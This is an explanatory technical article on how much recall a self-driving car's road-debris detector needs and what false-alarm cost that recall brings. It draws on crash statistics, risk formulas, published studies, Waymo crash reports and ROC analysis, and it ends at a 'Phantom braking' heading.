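# Detecting objects that are unsafe to run over: how much recall a self-driving car needs, and whether classifiers can reach it

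## What the car has to decide about an object on the road

Debris on roads includes tyres, strips of tread, ladders, mattresses, branches and sheets of plastic. A human driver who sees such an object ahead judges within a second or two whether to drive over it. A self-driving car's software has to make the same decision from sensor data. Its perception system turns the data into a description of the car's surroundings, and its motion planner uses that description to choose a path and a speed.

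Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway at dusk, and a dark shape lies in its lane 100 metres ahead. The shape may be a tyre, which can wreck the front of the car or throw it off course, or a crumpled tarp, which will do no harm. The car covers about 31 metres every second. If it brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), it needs about 93 metres to stop, which leaves a fifth of a second to identify the shape before it must brake. At 8 m/s², close to the limit for ordinary tyres on dry tarmac, it needs about 58 metres and has 1.4 seconds.

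### From sensor to steering

Self-driving cars carry some mix of cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records brightness and colour in fine detail but does not measure distance, although software can calculate it by comparing the images from two cameras mounted side by side (a stereo pair). Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives a cloud of points at measured distances. Radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures speed, but it shows shape only coarsely.

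*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016), a paper on detecting small obstacles, noted that lidar and radar were accurate but coarse and expensive, while stereo cameras were sharp and cheap but poor at judging long distances. Sensors have improved since 2016, but a small object far away still takes up little of the image. With the camera used in the paper, an object 20 cm high fills fewer than five rows of pixels at 100 metres.

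Next, in detection, the software finds a patch of the image, or a cluster of lidar points, that does not look like empty road. Classification labels it, for example as "car", "pedestrian" or "tyre", though many systems detect and classify in one step. Tracking then links the detections across frames (a frame is one camera image or one lidar sweep) into a single object with a position and a speed. Tracking also discards detections that last only a frame or two, which adds a short delay.

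Aurora (2021), a developer of self-driving lorries, published a clip that follows these stages. A box falls from a pickup truck ahead. The software detects it at once, cannot match it to any category it has learned, and tags it as a generic object. The perception system passes the box's current and predicted positions to the planner, and the vehicle stops. The clip illustrates that a vehicle can respond sensibly to an object its software cannot classify. It is a single example chosen by the company, so it is not evidence of how often the stages work.

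The planner has four options for the dark shape, and each needs something different:

- Driving over it is safe only if the object is harmless.
- Straddling it, with the object passing between the wheels, requires an object lower than the car's underside and narrower than the gap between the tyres, plus accurate steering.
- Steering around it takes free space to the side.
- Braking takes enough distance ahead, and nothing too close behind.

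### What makes an object unsafe to run over

A car needs to know more than an object's name to decide whether the object is safe to run over. An empty cardboard box collapses under the bumper, but the same box full of floor tiles can break the suspension, and the two look identical from 100 metres.

An object lower than the car's ground clearance may pass underneath, while a taller one hits the bumper or jams under the floor. The object's mass and stiffness determine how hard the blow is and whether the object or the car gives way. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a collision at 110 km/h involves about 13 times the energy of one at 30 km/h. The danger also depends on the vehicle, since a length of exhaust pipe that a lorry rolls over can bring down a motorcyclist.

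Pinggera and colleagues named size and material as the factors that make an object dangerous. In their tests, they treated objects less than 5 cm high as non-hazardous. This height limit is easy to apply, but a thin board with nails in it would count as non-hazardous.

The decision also depends on how much room the car has to avoid the object. Running over a rolled-up carpet is a needless risk if the next lane is empty, but slowing a little and driving over it may be the least dangerous option if there is traffic on both sides and a lorry close behind.

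A *hazard* is an object in the car's path that is unsafe to run over at the car's current speed. A *harmless object* is one the car can run over at that speed without meaningful risk. So the same piece of tyre tread can be a hazard at 110 km/h and harmless at 20 km/h.

*Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposes a set of tags for sorting traffic situations, from which testers can pick test cases. A static object on the car's intended path is "passable" if the car can drive over it, and "impassable" if the car can avoid an undesired interaction only by steering around it. These tags are useful for sorting situations but too coarse for deciding how to drive. They leave out straddling the object and stopping, they don't account for speed, and "passable" can include many things that will damage the car.

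European Union Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles, defines a passable object as one that the vehicle may roll over "without causing an unreasonable risk to the vehicle occupants or other road users". In one test, a vehicle approaching a passable object such as a manhole lid or a small branch must not start emergency braking harder than 5 m/s², at any speed up to its maximum. In another, it must avoid "unpassable" objects, such as a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or scooter, a fallen traffic sign or a ball. A manufacturer can therefore fail if its vehicle hits an unpassable object or brakes too hard for a passable one.

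The examples make it hard to draw a clear boundary. A fallen sign can lie nearly as flat as a manhole lid. A football would hardly dent a car, but lawmakers probably listed it because a child might run after it. The regulation sets no limits for height, weight or stiffness, so manufacturers and approval authorities have to decide borderline cases themselves. The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), deals mainly with automated parking and does not change the passable-object test.

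### Counting hits and misses

Measuring a detector means comparing what it flagged with what was on the road. The table below uses invented numbers for a car that has 1,000 encounters. An *encounter* is one approach to one object, from the first possible sighting until the car passes or hits it.

| | Flagged as a hazard | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless objects | 45 | 855 | 900 |
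| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts:

- *Recall* is the share of real hazards that the detector flags: 95 out of 100, or 95%.
- The *miss rate* is one minus recall: 5%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless objects that the detector flags as hazards: 45 out of 900, also 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged objects that really are hazards: 95 out of 140, or about 68%.

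Precision is much lower than recall here, even though the detector makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, because harmless objects outnumber hazards nine to one. Flagging even a small share of the harmless objects produces many false alarms.

Both kinds of mistake can hurt people. Aurora points out that a system with low recall may miss something important, while one with low precision may, for example, mistake a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle and stop the vehicle suddenly.

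Most detectors give each object a score, and engineers set a *threshold* above which the detector flags the object as a hazard. Lowering the threshold catches more real hazards but also flags more harmless objects. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Recall also depends on whether engineers count frames or encounters. At 20 frames a second, a three-second approach produces 60 frames of the same object. A detector that flags every tyre in 54 of those 60 frames has a per-frame recall of 90%. So does a detector that flags nine tyres out of ten in every frame and never flags the tenth, but a car using it would drive into one tyre in ten. Per encounter, the first detector has a recall of 100% and the second 90%.

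Recall per frame can't be converted into recall per approach by multiplying the chances of a miss, because the frames are not independent. The same black tyre lies on the same dark tarmac in the same poor light each time, and whatever hid it in the first frame will often hide it in the tenth. If the frames were independent, a detector with a 50% chance of catching the tyre in each one would miss it ten times running in only one of 1,024 approaches. Timing matters too, because a detector that first flags the tyre 30 metres away has still found it, but too late for the car to stop.

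Recall per encounter is the figure that matters for crashes, and from here on "recall" alone means recall per encounter. Researchers also publish recall per frame and recall per pixel, the share of a hazard's pixels that the detector marks. A *safety recall* is unrelated to these measures and is the legal procedure by which a manufacturer corrects a defect in its vehicles.

### How much harm debris does

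The recall a self-driving car needs depends partly on how often objects on the road cause harm. The best US estimates come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) and cover 2018 to 2023. The foundation is a charity with funding from motor clubs.

National crash databases do not record whether debris played a part, so the researchers worked in two steps. They first read 901 police reports from Michigan on crashes that looked as if they might involve debris, and worked out how many really did. They then applied those proportions to similar-looking crashes across the country. The results, as yearly averages, were:

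| What happened | Police-reported crashes | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object falling from or thrown up by another vehicle was in the collision | 23,284 | 2,237 | 17 |
| A vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 1,852 | 20 |
| A vehicle crashed after avoiding an object | 5,764 | 1,378 | 35 |
| Total | 53,287 | 5,467 | 72 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the totals are about 47,000 to 59,000 crashes and 55 to 89 deaths. The second and third rows are most similar to the case of the dark shape on the motorway, and together they account for about 30,000 crashes and 55 deaths a year.

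Nearly half of the deaths followed an attempt to avoid the object. These crashes were about seven times as likely to kill someone as crashes in which a vehicle hit an object lying in the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety warns that striking debris may sometimes be less dangerous than a sudden evasive manoeuvre. The figures are consistent with that warning, but we can't tell from them which choice is safer on average, because police reports leave out drivers who swerve successfully and drivers who run over something like a branch and carry on.

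Tyres were the most common object in the Michigan reports, appearing in 68 of the 426 crashes that involved debris. Other objects included furniture, ladders, timber, concrete and dead animals. The police could not identify the object in about a fifth of the crashes, after weighting.

Some papers still cite older figures. Pinggera and colleagues quoted 25,000 debris crashes a year from a 2004 report, but that figure is for 2001 and counts only debris from motor vehicles. They also quoted about 150 deaths from lost cargo in 2011. The AAA Foundation's previous study, *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (2016), put the yearly average at 50,658 crashes, 9,805 injuries and 125 deaths. It also found that debris crashes were about four times as likely as other crashes to happen on Interstate highways, where speeds are high. The foundation changed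 its method for the newer study, which reported 72 deaths, and advises against comparing the two, so the drop from 125 is not evidence that roads became safer.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes a death toll ten times as high. Its *Drive Safe* page attributes about 730 deaths and 17,000 injuries a year to objects in the road. NHTSA's *2023 Secure Vehicle Load fact sheet* gives what appear to be the same figures and says they cover 2016 to 2020, but does not explain how they were calculated. The congressional audit office, GAO, cited an earlier count from NHTSA data of about 440 deaths in 2010.

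Some of the gap may exist because the AAA researchers checked whether crashes actually involved debris. They started with a national total of 1,539 deaths over six years, or roughly 260 a year, in crashes that might have involved it. They then applied results from Michigan, where only 28% of the fatal and serious crashes they read about involved debris. Even the unchecked 260 is far below NHTSA's 730, so NHTSA is probably counting a wider class of collisions. The AAA estimate is better documented, but it could be too low if Michigan's severe crashes are unusual.

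Debris is a small part of road danger on either count. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6.14 million police-reported crashes and 41,025 deaths for 2023. The AAA averages are about 0.9% of that crash total and 0.2% of that death total. American vehicles covered 3,247 billion miles that year, which works out to about one police-reported debris crash for every 61 million miles. This is a crash rate for human drivers, not a miss rate, because none of these sources includes the objects that drivers noticed and passed safely.

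## How much recall safety demands

A car that misses a hazard usually drives into it, but most of these collisions burst a tyre or dent a bumper without injuring anyone. The recall a car needs therefore depends on how often it meets hazards, how often a miss does harm, and how much harm people will accept. Three quantities describe this:

- *T* is the tolerated harm, the number of harmful events per mile that people will accept from missed hazards.
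- *E* is the number of hazards the car encounters per mile.
- *S* is the chance that a miss causes the kind of harm counted in T.

If R is recall, the car misses E × (1 − R) hazards per mile, and a share S of those misses do harm. The harm per mile is therefore E × (1 − R) × S. Keeping it at or below T requires:

R ≥ 1 − T / (E × S)

Suppose people will accept one harmful event per billion miles (T = 10⁻⁹) and cars meet one hazard every 10,000 miles (E = 10⁻⁴). Over a billion miles, the cars meet 100,000 hazards. If one miss in 100 does harm (S = 0.01), the cars can miss 100 of those hazards, or 0.1%, so recall must be at least 99.9%. The table gives the required recall for other assumed values of E and S, with T fixed at 10⁻⁹.

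| Hazards per mile (E) | Chance that a miss does harm (S) | Misses allowed | Minimum recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (one per 100,000 miles) | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 10⁻⁴ (one per 10,000 miles) | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ (one per 10,000 miles) | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 10⁻³ (one per 1,000 miles) | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |

Making hazards ten times as common, or misses ten times as harmful, cuts the allowed misses by a factor of ten. If E × S is smaller than T, the formula gives a negative number, which means hazards are so rare or mild that a car with no detector would stay within the limit.

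### Which of these numbers are known

T is a choice, but we can compare it with the record of human drivers. The AAA Foundation estimates that about 3,230 people a year are injured in US crashes where a vehicle hits an object lying in the road or tries to avoid one. Americans drove 3,247 billion miles in 2023, so this is about one injury per billion miles. Setting T = 10⁻⁹ therefore roughly means requiring no more injuries per mile from road debris than human drivers have.

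The same T would be far too lenient if harm meant a death. These crashes kill 55 people a year, or one per 59 billion miles, so a car that killed one person per billion miles this way would be about 60 times as deadly as human drivers.

S is partly known. The foundation's figures work out to about eight injuries per 100 police-reported crashes in which a vehicle hit an object lying in the road. The rate for all such collisions must be lower, because drivers who burst a tyre and change it at the roadside seldom call the police. An S of 0.1 is therefore probably too high as an average over all roads, and 0.01 is a guess. An S of 0.1 may still suit motorways, where speeds are higher.

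E is the least certain of the three. Police reports cover crashes but not the hazards that drivers saw and avoided, so they give only a lower bound of one hazard per 134 million miles. The true rate must be far higher, but the values in the table are guesses that span a factor of 100. A company with a large fleet could estimate E from its recordings, but it would need an independent way to find the hazards its detector had missed.

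Using an average S can also misstate the harm. If one hazard in ten is a heavy object with a 9.1% chance of causing an injury when the car misses it, and the other nine are light objects with a 0.1% chance, the average is 1%. With E = 10⁻⁴, the required recall is then 99.9%. A detector with that recall would cause about nine times the tolerated harm if it missed only heavy objects, and a tenth of it if it missed only light ones. It is safer to calculate the harm separately for each kind of object and add up the results.

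### A detection has to come in time

A detection prevents a collision only if the car can still react. A car's stopping distance is its speed times the delay before braking, plus the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car travels 14.5 metres during a delay of 0.5 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 70 metres, for a total of about 85 metres.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² |
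|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 16 m | 21 m |
| 45 mph | 44 m | 61 m |
| 65 mph | 85 m | 120 m |
| 75 mph | 110 m | 157 m |

The half-second has to cover detection, classification, tracking, planning and the time the brakes take to build up pressure. Each extra tenth of a second adds about three metres to the stopping distance at 65 mph.

Recall therefore has to be measured at a distance that suits the car's speed. Suppose a detector flags 99.9% of hazards by the time they are 30 metres away, but only 98% by 85 metres. If the car has to brake to a stop, the detector's useful recall is 99.9% at 25 mph and 98% at 65 mph. High recall at 85 metres is hard to achieve with a camera, because a small object fills only a few rows of pixels at that distance.

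A late detection still helps. If a car travelling at 65 mph first detects a tyre 60 metres away, it will hit the tyre at about 38 mph, with roughly a third of the original energy. If it first detects the tyre 30 metres away, it will hit it at about 57 mph. Late detections do not count towards recall here, but they reduce S. If the next lane is free, the car may also be able to steer around the object in less distance than it needs to stop.

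### From perception errors to crashes

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar calculation for collisions with other vehicles. To estimate a car's mean time between failures (MTBF), here the average driving time between collisions, it multiplies the rate of perception errors by the share of driving time in which an error would cause a collision. That share plays much the same role as S, and one divided by the target MTBF gives the tolerated harm per hour instead of per mile.

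The estimate of the share comes from drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. A car counted as in danger if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was closing on that vehicle and could reach it within five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

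The weighted average is 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would end in a collision. In German accident statistics, human drivers have one crash with serious or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours of motorway driving. To average 100,000 hours between collisions, close to the human figure, a car could have at most one severe miss per 20,000 hours. A target of 10 million hours would allow one per 2 million hours.

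Oboril and colleagues then calculated how often a car would collide if it used PointPillars, a lidar detector with a recall of around 90%. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector missed three objects in ways that could have caused a severe crash, for a total of 17 frames. They counted each frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour and a collision about every 0.4 hours.

That result is more a worked example than a forecast. The researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They also noted that a real self-driving car would combine several sensors and do much better. The same calculation would give a collision every 2.3 hours if it counted three missed objects instead of 17 missed frames, but three misses are too few for a reliable rate.

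The model also treats misses and dangerous situations as independent, which is doubtful for debris. Heavy rain makes objects harder to see and lengthens the stopping distance, so misses may be more common in the conditions where they do the most harm.

#### Only some patterns of error are dangerous

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposed a template for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Existing safety cases included how often a vehicle might crash and how accurate its detector was, but did not show how the two were related. The template connects them through "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it.

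The crash rate for each pattern is how often the situation arises, times how often the detector makes the dangerous sequence of errors in it, times how often that sequence ends in a crash. These factors correspond to E, the miss rate and S. Errors that could not cause a crash add nothing to the sum.

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and its detector, PointPillars, processes ten frames a second. Missing the stopped car in one frame does no harm, because the tracker keeps it until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In physics calculations and simulation, the shortest dangerous interruption of braking was 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore becomes possible only if the detector misses the stopped car in at least 14 of the approach's maximum of 55 frames.

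PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. The researchers raised these figures to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error, since they had only 67 crowded frames. At these higher rates, if each frame is an independent trial, the chance of 14 or more misses in an approach is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000. A detector that finds the car in roughly 95% of frames could therefore have a recall of 99.99% per encounter.

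That figure assumes independence, which, as Salay and colleagues point out, suits typical cars but fails for unusual ones. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach, recall could not exceed 99.9%, however well it did on the rest. Debris varies more than cars do, so the problem is likely to be worse for debris.

The example also shows how strongly the required recall depends on E. It assumes one stopped car every 500 metres, or about 3.2 per mile. The car meets stopped cars so often that even at 99.99% recall, the upper limit is one crash every 3,100 miles. Debris is much rarer, so the same recall would allow far fewer crashes.

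#### Where the detector has to be reliable

A missed object matters only if the car could collide with it. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to define the "perception zone", the area where detection errors matter. A zone is "complete" if it contains every object that could be dangerous, and "sound" if it contains nothing else. Completeness is essential, but a zone that is too large only makes the detector's test stricter than necessary.

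The simplest zone is a circle around the car with a radius equal to its stopping distance plus an allowance for its size, but this doesn't account for where other vehicles are heading. The NVIDIA researchers instead used a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to calculate whether the car and another vehicle could collide before the car stopped. They did this for every combination of position, direction and speed, and allowed for any steering and acceleration within set limits.

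The researchers tested this on false alarms, which are vehicles the detector reported that were not there. Of 4,644 false alarms, just over 300 fell inside the circle and only 35 fell inside the calculated zone. Of those 35, 13 were outside the circle, so the circle was too large in some directions and too small in others. They left missed objects to future work, so these numbers don't measure recall.

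The approach is easier to apply to debris, because a tyre lying on the road does not steer or accelerate. Its zone is roughly the strip of road the car could cover before stopping, about 85 metres long at 65 mph. A test could leave out objects beside that strip and require the detector to flag each hazard ahead before the car came within stopping distance of it. Rolling or bouncing debris would need a wider zone.

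### Detecting a hazard and still hitting it

A car with perfect recall can still crash if its driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, makes a bad decision. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that bad policy decisions are a bigger danger than imperfect recall.

In their model, a simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers took the rates of movement between states from recordings of human drivers. They then varied the reliability of the perception system and the driving policy, and calculated the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours of driving.

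With a perfect driving policy and a perception system that missed one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident was 0.1% and of a minor one 0.12%. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a serious accident was 1.2% and of a minor one just over 2%. The second pair of figures is 12 to 17 times as high as the first, though Popov and colleagues describe the gap as two orders of magnitude.

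The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets a probability per hazard against a failure rate over time. The study doesn't show that a probability of 10⁻³ per hazard is as realistic, or as hard to achieve, as a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The perception-only experiments also assume that the car detects every hazard after a short delay, and that no accident can happen before it does. The recorded drivers braked often, so a perception system that overlooked one hazard in 1,000 would overlook many in 9,100 hours. An accident probability of 0.1% is possible only because almost all of those oversights end harmlessly, which amounts to choosing a very small S in the recall formula.

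The assumption of a harmless delay excludes the most important case for a tyre on a motorway, where the car drives into the tyre without ever flagging it. Popov and colleagues also combined both kinds of failure in experiments and concluded that the driving policy had the dominant effect. But the experiments with the less reliable policy also used the less reliable perception, so they do not fully separate the two effects.

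The study's broader point still holds, and a recent safety recall is an example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo driverless taxis that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. According to the filing, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Higher detection recall would not help when a car recognises a danger but responds wrongly.

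The formula can include such mistakes. Let F be the share of detected hazards that the car handles badly enough to hit, and assume that these collisions are as harmful as those after a miss. The requirement becomes:

E × [(1 − R) + R × F] × S ≤ T

With T = 10⁻⁹, E = 10⁻⁴ and S = 0.01, the car can hit at most one hazard in 1,000, whatever the cause. If the driving policy causes half of those collisions, recall must rise from 99.9% to about 99.95%. If the policy mishandles more than one detected hazard in 1,000, even perfect recall is not enough.

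### Waymo's collisions with debris

Field data could in principle replace some of these assumptions. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, nearly 51 million more than it had reported three months earlier.

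Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis, republishes individual crash reports. Six of them describe collisions between Waymo cars and debris:

- Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10006*: a front tyre hit debris at 35 mph in Phoenix in February 2025, and the car needed a tow.
- *Report 30270-10909*: a front tyre hit debris at 10 mph during a right turn in San Francisco in May 2025, and the car needed a tow.
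- *Report 30270-7969*: a car hit a small rectangular object in the middle of its lane at 25 mph in Tempe, Arizona, in June 2024. The impact damaged a tyre, and the car needed a tow.
- *Report 30270-8146*: a car hit a small round object in the middle of its lane at 44 mph in Chandler, Arizona, in June 2024.
- *Report 30270-8634*: a car hit debris at 36 mph in Phoenix in June 2024.
- *Report 30270-11146*: the vehicle ahead struck debris in Austin in June 2025 and set it moving, and the Waymo car then hit it at 31 mph.

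None of the six reports lists an injury. They are only examples, and a full count would be laborious because it requires reading the written accounts. The entry for what the car hit can be just "Other, see Narrative", as it is in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a seventh debris collision, also without injuries. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written accounts confidential. One crash can also produce several reports, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

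If all seven collisions happened during Waymo's driverless miles, there was at least one per 39 million miles. Human drivers have one police-reported collision with an object lying in the road per 134 million miles. Waymo had to report damage that a private motorist would usually just pay to repair, so these rates don't show that Waymo hits debris more often than people do. In June 2025, NHTSA added a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes, so a later fall in reports could come from the new threshold. Waymo (2025) had to adjust its own safety statistics for the change.

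Even a perfect count of collisions would not give recall, because the reports do not record how often the cars encountered hazards. If there were 27 collisions, or one per 10 million miles, and each followed a miss, recall would be 99.99% with Waymo's cars meeting a hazard every 1,000 miles, 99.9% with one every 10,000 miles, and 99% with one every 100,000.

A car can also hit an object that its software detected, either because the software wrongly classified it as harmless or because the car had no room to avoid it. In Austin, the debris was already moving when the car hit it. The reports also omit some missed detections because the object passed between the wheels or did no damage worth reporting.

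The severity data are just as limited. Seven collisions without an injury are compatible with an S of either 0.01 or 0.1. All the reported speeds were moderate, so these collisions provide little evidence about motorways. A fleet that caused exactly one injury per billion miles would be expected to cause about 0.27 injuries over 271.3 million miles, so an injury-free record over that distance could not confirm that Waymo meets the target.

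### Does recall have to be near-perfect?

The case for near-perfect recall is strongest on motorways. A collision at 65 mph is more likely to injure someone, which pushes S towards 0.1, and the driver behind has less time to react. With S at 0.1 and one hazard per 10,000 miles, the required recall is 99.99%. Oboril and colleagues argue that self-driving cars should be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers. Applying that standard to debris would lower T by the same factor and raise the required recall to between 99.999% and 99.9999%.

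But debris causes only about 0.2% of US road deaths. Waymo claims, based on its own analysis, that its cars have 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions. If this is even roughly right, such a car could do worse than people on debris and still be much safer overall. Tolerating ten times the human injury rate from debris would lower the required recall from 99.9% to 99%, with E = 10⁻⁴ and S = 0.01. Requiring higher recall could delay cars that would prevent many other crashes, and higher recall also brings more false alarms, which have their own dangers.

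A good overall record still isn't enough, because it can hide a particular weakness. For this reason, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) divides crashes into 11 types to compare Waymo with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Regulators also look at specific failures. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's collisions with stationary and semi-stationary objects. A company cannot expect a low total crash rate to excuse a defect that makes its cars hit things they should avoid.

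Matching human drivers on injuries from debris is a reasonable minimum, since the car then removes other dangers without adding a new one. With one hazard per 10,000 miles, this means a recall of 99.9% to 99.99%, depending on S. It is fair to call that range "near-perfect", but not every detector needs it on every road. If hazards turn out to be ten times rarer, the range falls to between 99% and 99.9%.

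The car can also reduce the demands on its detector by slowing down. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph cuts the stopping distance from 85 to 44 metres, so the detector gets a larger and clearer view of the object before the car has to brake. The lower speed also roughly halves the energy of any collision. Slowing down may therefore make an otherwise inadequate detector good enough for a motorway at night.

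## What high recall costs in false alarms

A detector that flags every object has a recall of 100%, but a car that relied on it would brake for every leaf and carrier bag. Engineers can always reach a recall of 99.9% or 99.99% by setting the threshold low enough, though false alarms increase steeply as recall approaches 100%.

### The ROC curve

Engineers plot this trade-off as a *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. Each point on the curve is one threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, until the detector flags everything at the top right corner. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge before levelling off.

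The *area under the curve*, a common summary of the whole plot, is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A simple model shows how quickly false alarms build up. Suppose the scores of harmless objects form a bell curve, and the scores of hazards form a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher up the scale. The curves overlap because some harmless objects resemble hazards. Statisticians call the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, d′ ("d-prime"). If the threshold is t standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, then:

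recall = Φ(d′ − t)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre.

At 99.99% recall, a detector with d′ = 4 gives false alarms on 39% of harmless objects, even though it looks excellent by other measures. The area under its ROC curve is about 0.998, and a threshold halfway between the two centres gives an *equal error rate* of 2.3%, meaning that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 2.3%. But 99.99% recall requires a threshold 3.72 standard deviations below the centre of the hazard curve, which is only 0.28 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve.

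The table applies the model to 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hazards.

| Recall | False-alarm rate, d′ = 4 | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate, d′ = 6 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.7% | 466 | 18% | 0.01% | 1 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 18% | about 1,800 | 5.3% | 0.18% | 18 | 85% |
| 99.99% | 39% | about 3,850 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 112 | 47% |

With d′ = 4, raising recall from 99% to 99.99% catches about one more hazard and adds nearly 3,400 false alarms. With d′ = 6, the same increase in recall adds about 110 false alarms.

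If a car meets one hazard and 99 harmless objects every 10,000 miles, a false-alarm rate of 39% means one false alarm every 260 miles, and a rate of 1.1% means one every 9,000 miles. Waymo's driverless cars drove nearly 51 million miles in three months of 2026, so at the 39% rate they would have had almost 200,000 false alarms.

Most of this difference doesn't show up in the area under the curve, which is 0.998 for one detector and 0.99999 for the other. The area covers every threshold, including many that no car would use. The false-alarm rate at the recall the car needs is more useful.

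The model is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the scores of even the hardest hazards follow the same bell curve as the rest. Suppose d′ is 6, but one hazard in 1,000 scores like a harmless object. Out of 10,000 hazards, about ten would be like this, and a recall of 99.99% allows only one miss. The detector would have to catch nine of those ten, which it can do only by also flagging nine out of ten harmless objects.

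### When a false alarm is worth it

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an object is a hazard, C_miss the cost of missing a hazard, and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Ignoring the object then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when:

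p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should respond to any object whose probability of being unsafe is above a threshold of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That includes an object that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Most of the objects the car flags may well be harmless, so low precision alone does not prove that engineers set the threshold badly.

The same rule also limits how much recall is worth having. If d′ is 4, hazards make up 1% of objects, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold gives a recall of 99.5% and a false-alarm rate of 7.8%. A recall of 99.99% makes sense only if a miss is about 96,000 times as bad.

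Suppose one in 100 misses injures someone, and one in 100,000 needless emergency stops does, so that a miss is 1,000 times as likely to cause an injury. Over 10,000 objects, the detector with 99.5% recall causes about 0.013 injuries, counting both misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold to reach 99.99% recall almost eliminates injuries from misses, but the additional false alarms triple the total to about 0.039.

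When the recall target and the cost rule conflict like this, no threshold can satisfy both. Engineers can instead improve the detector or make false alarms less harmful. A detector with d′ = 6 would have a recall of 99.96% and a false-alarm rate of 0.45% at the same cost ratio.

#### Trusting a probability of 0.1%

The rule works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate near the threshold. They are *calibrated* if one in 1,000 objects rated 0.1% likely to be hazards is actually a hazard. Checking this takes a lot of data, because 10,000 objects with that rating should include only about ten hazards.

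Small errors in the estimated probability matter. If the detector gives an object a 0.05% chance of being unsafe to run over when the true chance is 1%, the car drives on, even though the expected harm from ignoring the object is ten times that from braking. An accuracy test that treats everything below 50% as "harmless" would not reveal the error.

Unusual objects make the problem worse. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, notes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in situations missing from their training data. Calibration can also fail when a car moves to a different road. If hazards make up one object in 1,000 there instead of one in 100, the odds that an object with a given score is a hazard are about a tenth of what they were.

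### Phantom braking

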